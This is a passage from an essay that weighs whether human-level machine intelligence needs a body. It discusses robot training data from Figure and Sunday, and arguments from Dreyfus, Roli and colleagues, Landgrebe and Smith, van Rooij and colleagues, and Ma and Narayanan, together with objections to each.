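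Other companies have moved partly in Brooks's direction. Sunday collects human data with gloves that match the shape and sensors of Memo's hands. The gloves cost about $200 to make, according to News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026). Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a robot with touch sensors in its fingertips, but Figure still collects its human data with phones and worn cameras. Such a robot can use touch when it practises a chore, but it can't learn from video how the action felt to a person.

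### A body to learn with, or better data

Robots may lag behind because a learner has to acquire physical skill through its own body, by trying movements and finding out what they do. That would support the practical claim that engineers need bodies or close substitutes. Another possible explanation is that machines can learn physical skill from recordings, but engineers have not yet collected the right ones. If so, a machine could learn much of that skill from recordings of people moving, as language models already learn from people's writing.

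Figure's *Introducing Index* takes the second view and calls generalisation "a data problem". Index is Figure's collection of human video. To test its value, Figure trained two models on the three chores. They were identical except that one started from random weights and the other had been pretrained on Index. In the unfamiliar homes, the pretrained model succeeded in 56% of trials and the other in 9%, or 8.3% by Levi's account.

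Sunday found something similar. Without pretraining on its human data, its model folded clothes successfully 96% of the time under familiar conditions but only 14% of the time under new ones. Pretraining on an eighth of the data raised success under new conditions to 90%, and with all of the data the model succeeded in all 50 attempts. In a separate test that also used an eighth of the data, the model succeeded 76% of the time when the examples were chosen for quality and 44% of the time when they were chosen at random.

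These comparisons are good evidence that a robot can benefit from experience gained in other bodies, but they don't show that recordings are enough. Both robots practised or saw demonstrations of their chores before the test, and Sunday's learned from its mistakes on a fleet of robots in the company's offices. Helix 02's controller for balance and movement learned entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 settings at once, so it still learned through a body, though not a physical one.

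Practice might help a robot even after it has learned from excellent recordings. A skilled person rarely drops a towel while folding it, so recordings contain few examples of how to recover. A robot that makes a small mistake can reach a position that no recording shows, choose a worse movement there and get further from anything it has learned. Practice exposes the robot to its own mistakes. But the problem could still be a gap in the data, which people might fill by recording many clumsy attempts and recoveries.

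A lack of video no longer seems to be the main obstacle. According to Levi, Figure says that Index grows by about 35 minutes of video every second, or some 50,000 hours a day. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day would need more than 11 years to experience that much. Children learn to handle objects well with far less experience, so either the videos lack something that children get or children learn from their experience much more efficiently. Touch, control over their own movements and what they inherit are all plausible explanations.

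An experiment could separate the effect of controlling a body from the effect of the data a body provides. Researchers could let one robot learn a difficult task by touch, such as fastening buttons, while recording everything it sees, feels and does. They could then train a second model only on those recordings, without letting it control a robot or a simulation, much as Held and Hein's passive kittens saw what the active ones saw. They would then put both models in identical robots, prevent further learning, and test them on clothes that were new to both. Comparing the second model with a third, trained on the same recordings without the touch data, would show how much touch adds.

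If the second model caught up with the first as the recordings grew, its shortfall would have come from a lack of data. If it stayed behind no matter how many recordings it received, while the first kept improving, that would be strong evidence that a learner needs to control a body. The researchers would have to include plenty of failed attempts, or the second model might fall behind only because its recordings didn't show how to recover. The third model would test Brooks's argument directly. If robots learned to fasten unfamiliar buttons without any record of touch, they would have gained a skill that he thinks can't be learned from video.

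## Arguments that no machine without a living body could match us

Experiments with robots can show whether, in practice, engineers need to give a machine a body. The claim that no machine without a living body could match human intelligence is harder to test because it covers every possible machine, including ones nobody has thought of. No number of failed machines could prove it, so its defenders have to argue from general principles about skill, life or computation.

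### Dreyfus on know-how

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known early argument in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. AI researchers were then writing programs that stored facts and followed explicit rules. Dreyfus thought that no set of rules could be enough, because someone has to recognise when a rule applies. Most people know how close to stand to someone they are talking to, but the right distance depends on how well they know each other, how noisy the room is and whether one of them has a cold. A rule that covered all this would need exceptions, and recognising the exceptions would need further rules. Dreyfus concluded that people must at some point rely on know-how instead of rules, and that they acquire it by living in a body among other people. A computer that could only follow rules would lack this know-how.

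This was a good objection to the programs of the time. A trained neural network also follows exact rules, but they are rules of arithmetic, not rules about how close to stand to someone. Its engineers never write down what is relevant in a conversation, so they don't face the regress that Dreyfus described.

Dreyfus saw this and revised his argument when he reissued the book in 1992. He told a story, possibly a legend, about a network that seemed to have learned to spot tanks hidden among trees, but had instead learned the difference in lighting between the days when the photographs with and without tanks were taken. A network may generalise from the wrong similarity, and Dreyfus thought it would generalise as people do only if it had needs and a body like ours. Rafiee and Sutton, who draw on his later work, add that things look graspable or climbable only to a creature that can grasp or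 climb.

This form of the argument does apply to systems that learn, but it doesn't show that a body is necessary. The network in the story failed because of the photographs it was given, and photographs taken in all weathers would have corrected it. People also write down which similarities matter to them. A reader who can't climb, for example, can still learn from a text that a chair will do instead of a ladder. How much of our know-how a machine can learn this way is a practical question, and the answer may well differ between conversation and handling buttons.

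### A vat that works like a body

Philosophers often imagine a brain that lives in a vat while a computer feeds it signals. In 2011, Evan Thompson and Diego Cosmelli argued that the vat would have to supply oxygen, sugar and hormones and remove waste, adjusting all of these as the brain's activity changed. It would also have to send the brain the signals that senses would send, and alter them whenever the brain tried to move. Much of the brain's activity comes from within and serves to regulate the body, so the vat would have to respond to that as well. They concluded that such a vat would be a substitute body, so the thought experiment doesn't show that a brain could do without one.

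Their argument was about conscious experience, but it applies just as well to what a brain can do. It is convincing about human brains, but it extends to machines only if anything with human-level intelligence must work as a human brain does. A brain needs a carefully regulated blood supply because it is made of living cells. A computer needs electricity and cooling, and neither has to change from moment to moment with what a program is computing.

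Even an exact software copy of a brain might need only a simulated body, because it would need the right signals, not the organs that normally produce them. Fellous and colleagues count simulated systems as embodied, so a good enough simulation would be a body by their definition.

Colarossi, in *Focusing On The Brain, Ignoring the Body*, argues that a simulated world would not be enough. He bases this on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that we perceive the world through what our bodies can do in it. Colarossi's example is *The Sims*, a computer game whose characters appear to eat, sleep and go to work but only carry out programmed steps and never learn from what happens to them. But that is a limitation of the game. The simulated creatures at Stanford learned to cross rough ground, and Figure's robot learned to balance in simulation before it used the same skill on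 real floors.

Colarossi also argues that the characters have no inner life, which is a point about consciousness. The philosopher John Searle made the related remark in 1980 that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched. But a simulated pocket calculator still gives correct answers. A plan or a diagnosis is more like the calculator's answer than like rain because it consists of information, so it is just as useful when it comes from a simulation.

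### Organisms and goals of their own

Some biologists think that only a living thing could match human intelligence, so even a robot with an excellent body would fall short. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman argue that robots and bodiless programs have the same limitation because both run algorithms.

Part of their case is that a generally intelligent agent must be able to choose its own goals. They argue that it can have goals only if it wants something, and can want something only if it has needs. Organisms have needs because they have to keep rebuilding themselves. For example, an enzyme speeds up reactions that help make and maintain a cell's other parts, and those parts make more of the enzyme. If this stops, the cell dies. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, likewise argues that living systems can set their own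 goals because they manufacture themselves, and that algorithms can't.

The other part of the argument is about new uses for things. An affordance is an opportunity or obstacle that something presents to an agent with particular goals and abilities. Stuart Kauffman's favourite example is a screwdriver, which can also open a tin of paint or wedge a door shut. Nobody can list all its uses in advance, because they depend on what else is around and what someone is trying to do. Roli and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can deal with affordances, and that only organisms can discover new ones.

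There may well be no complete list of a screwdriver's uses, but an algorithm doesn't need one. A multiplication program can compute any product without storing a list of products. Thomas Ray had no list of uses for the copying code in Tierra, yet his programs' descendants evolved to exploit their neighbours' code. The simulated cheetah found a way to travel on its back without anyone specifying that option. Roli and colleagues could answer that these systems only explored possibilities that their simulations' rules already allowed, but animals are likewise limited to uses that the laws of physics allow. To establish a difference, Roli and colleagues would have to show that organisms do something that no computation could reproduce, and the lack of a list doesn't show that.

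They also appeal to human insight. One example is a number puzzle that is hard to solve by algebra but easy for someone who notices that the answers count the closed loops in the digits. In such a puzzle, 8809 would give 6, because each 8 has two loops and the 0 and the 9 have one each. They also cite the mathematician Andrew Wiles, who compared proving Fermat's Last Theorem to stumbling around a dark room until he found the light switch, then starting again in the next room. They conclude that insights are not algorithmic. But Wiles was describing how discovery felt, and people can't tell from the feeling what process produced it. A computer has since verified many of the new proofs that OpenAI's model wrote, so an algorithm can produce at least some results of the kind people reach through insight.

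The part about goals is harder to answer, because engineers normally choose the rewards that a machine learns from. Some researchers instead reward an agent for getting better at predicting or controlling its surroundings, so that its goals depend more on its own state. Rafiee and Sutton accept that nobody has yet built an agent whose standards come from its own need to maintain itself. They ask what self-maintenance would mean for a machine, and whether it might involve its battery, hardware or learned skills.

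A commenter in the forum discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* replies that a language model already has the kind of internal history that organisms have, because its weights preserve what it has learned. This is a fair point about memory, but it doesn't answer the argument from self-maintenance, because the weights don't repair the computer or supply its electricity.

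A better reply is that a machine may not need goals of its own to perform well. Animals feel hunger because of natural selection, not by choice. An engineer who designs a bridge because her employer told her to may use just as much intelligence as one who chose the project. Human goals can also be remote from survival. Andrew Wiles did not need to prove Fermat's Last Theorem to stay alive, so it isn't clear why a machine would have to struggle for survival before it could pursue a goal intelligently.

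However, deciding what is worth doing is itself an ability, and Jaeger now centres his case on it. According to the notes for the podcast interview *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (Brain Inspired, 2026), he sees judging which problems are relevant as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI. Researchers could test this by asking people and machines to propose research questions, then checking years later which proved fruitful. A machine that did as well as experts by using standards learned from people would have matched them without being alive.

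Roli and colleagues allow that algorithms might yield AI systems with "quite impressive and general abilities". They deny only that these systems would have fully general intelligence, which by their definition includes setting and adjusting one's own goals. A program could therefore equal people at every task anyone gave it and still not meet their definition. Their conclusion is weaker than the necessity claim, which is about performance.

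### Whether a builder has to predict the brain

In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue from mathematics instead of biology. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their reasoning in steps, of which these are the essential ones:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. Nobody can make a mathematical model that predicts such a system.
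3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and mind in software, which would require a model of that kind.
4. Human-level machine intelligence is therefore impossible.

A complex system's next behaviour can depend on its whole history, so averaging its behaviour over many occasions loses information. In conversation, for example, the meaning of "fine" may depend on a remark from an hour earlier. Landgrebe and Smith consider mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. They also think a machine can't master language from examples, because no sample of past conversations would be adequate for the next one.

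Rapaport objects that they show at most that the mathematics we know is inadequate. To prove impossibility, they would have to rule out kinds of model that nobody has invented. He doubts they have considered even all the existing kinds, since they name only three types of logic that computers can handle and he can name several more. He also points out that experts they cite on complex systems describe such systems as algorithmic.

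Their third premise is the weakest. Rapaport distinguishes simulating a behaviour (producing the same outputs from the same inputs) from emulating it (also producing them in the same way). Two programs can sort a list alphabetically by completely different methods. To match people, a machine would need to perform within the human range, and people vary so much that there is no standard brain to copy. It doesn't have to be perfect either. A self-driving car that has fewer serious accidents than human drivers is good enough, even if nobody can prove that it will never crash.

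Taking part in a conversation also doesn't require predicting it exactly. People can talk with a friend over dinner without knowing exactly what she will say. Similarly, a weather model can't predict whether it will rain in Paris a year from today, but it can produce a year of realistic weather.

Engineers can also build things whose behaviour they can't predict. Language models, for example, often surprise the people who trained them. Natural selection built the brain without modelling it. If Landgrebe and Smith deny that today's chatbots have mastered language, they need to say which conversations a chatbot could never manage.

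### A theorem about learning from human behaviour

Unlike the other arguments, the one van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) includes a formal proof. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so their argument doesn't depend on life or bodies. They claim that nobody can feasibly find the right program by learning from data.

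They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has examples of situations and of what people did in them. She wants a program that responds to new situations as people might. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the ones that people might show in situation s. A program A is good enough if

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly chosen situation. On the right, |B_s| / |B| is the probability that a random guess would be human-like. If people might take any of 10 of 1,000 possible actions, it is 1%. The last term, ε(n), is the margin by which the program has to beat guessing. This margin can be very small and can shrink as situations become more complicated, but no faster than 1 divided by some power of n, the number of binary digits needed to describe a situation.

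Van Rooij and colleagues also make her job easier in other ways. Her data contain no errors and come from exactly the right distribution. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. They guarantee that a good enough program exists, and her method has to find it only some of the time.

They conclude that the problem is still intractable, which means that no method can solve it in a time that grows only as a power of n. When n is 100, a method that takes n^3 steps needs a million, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30.

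The proof works by contradiction, using a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The task is to determine, from sample inputs with yes-or-no labels, whether a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable, given standard assumptions in computer science.

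Now suppose that Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method. We could run it on the samples several times and test the resulting programs on fresh samples. If the best program clearly beat chance, that would rule out the second possibility, so a perfect program would have to exist. If none did, we could be confident that there was no perfect program. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so no such learning method can exist.

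Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the flaw in the data the proof uses. Dr Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the proof runs it on whatever samples Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, which may have nothing to do with people. A method could learn human behaviour and still fail on those samples. The theorem therefore shows only that no method can learn every pattern a computer can generate, which researchers have known since the 1980s.

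The same proof would apply to recognising the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which neural networks learned to do in 2012. It would even apply to telling whether a picture is brighter or darker than a medium grey. Both tasks are learnable because the data have structure and engineers can choose a method that suits it. Convolutional networks, for example, have a built-in preference that suits photographs, which Guerzhoy calls an inductive bias. Human behaviour has structure too. Chess players make legal moves, and people mostly write grammatical sentences.

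To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that this particular distribution is hard to learn. Guerzhoy considers arguing from the fact that people can carry out algorithms whose outputs nobody can learn to predict, such as encrypting messages with a secret key. But without the key, neither a person nor a machine could predict the messages, so this wouldn't reveal any human ability that machines lack. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is feasible to learn.

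Children come to behave like other people after a limited amount of experience, which gives some reason to think such learning is possible, at least for a learner with the right start. Innate wiring of the kind Zador describes would be the child's inductive bias, and the theorem does not rule out engineers finding a bias that works as well.

Behaving like a person is also different from being as capable as one. Van Rooij and colleagues write of "human(-like or -level)" cognition as if one result covered both, but under their formula, a program scores only for doing what people might do. A program that found a chess move no human would consider, or never made a slip in long division, would score lower for it. They expect rigorous tests to keep exposing differences between AI systems and people, and they may be right. Such differences matter a great deal to psychologists who want a model of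 the mind, but they don't show that the machine is less able.

### Embodiment or only grounding

In 2026, researchers still disagreed about whether general intelligence requires a body. In a report on an August 2025 workshop, Fellous and colleagues hypothesise that embodiment is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient. They reason that every agreed example of an intelligent agent has a body, and that the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees is continuous with our own.

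This is good support for the origin claim but not for necessity. Every agreed example of intelligence is also made of living cells and descends from the same early organisms, but few people would infer from this alone that intelligence requires DNA. Fellous and colleagues also suggest that language models perhaps already show simulated general intelligence, and that embodiment may turn it into actual general intelligence. If the simulated kind can do all the same tasks, the two don't differ in performance.

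Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence requires grounding but not embodiment. They take five established definitions of intelligence and extract four properties that would satisfy them all: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They say a program could have each of these in a purely digital environment. Prediction needs no grounding, as language models show. The other three do, because a program couldn't tell good outcomes from bad ones or find out what its actions cause unless its environment responded consistently to what it did. That environment could be a file system or the internet. In their view, survival is only a long and difficult goal in a complicated world, and an equally demanding digital goal could replace it.

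One proposed example is a program on a server that can write files, create its own tools and browse the internet, and whose task is to earn a certain amount of money. It might sell small pieces of software, compare how much each kind of work earns, and do more of whatever pays best. A cooperative human transfers money for it and gets it past websites that block bots, but all the ideas have to come from the program. This is a plausible picture of a capable agent, but it is less clear that the agent works without a body, because it relies on a human's when it needs one.

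The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they define embodiment differently. Ma and Narayanan define it as presence in the physical world, which excludes simulated robots, while Fellous and colleagues count simulated robots as embodied. Both could therefore accept a mind that developed in a simulated body, and neither side's conclusion requires a living body. They still disagree about agents like the one on the server, which has tools and an environment but nothing resembling limbs.

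Much of Ma and Narayanan's conclusion about those agents follows from their definitions. Their definition of an agent does not require a body. They count emotion, consciousness and the ability to create new goals as features of human intelligence that intelligence in general can lack, which rules out Roli and colleagues' argument by definition. They also define intelligence as mastery of one's own environment, so a program whose environment is the internet does not need to understand how cups tip over.

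If the four properties are enough for intelligence, and a program without a body could have them all, then it follows that intelligence doesn't require a body. But human-level intelligence includes physical intuition, such as foreseeing that a sleeve will catch or that a stack of plates will fall, and Ma and Narayanan's shorter list isn't enough for that. They reply that a system could in principle learn physical intuition from images and sound, and they cite programs that have learned something about gravity by watching. Yet they concede that embodied experience "may be the only tractable way to model physical intuition", and that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems. Someone could therefore accept their argument that a body isn't necessary in principle and still believe that a machine will need one in practice.

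Bakshi (2026) reaches a similar position in *What General Intelligence Requires*. He includes embodiment among 23 constraints on general intelligence, and objects that current robot models learn language before movement, reversing the order in which children form concepts. But he says the claim that a system without a body can't achieve general intelligence "goes beyond the available evidence". He defends only the weaker claim that bodies provide cognitive structures that training on language alone can't. This is hard to reconcile with his rule that the list should include only what any general intelligence would need, since a machine might get those structures from video, simulation or recordings of touch.
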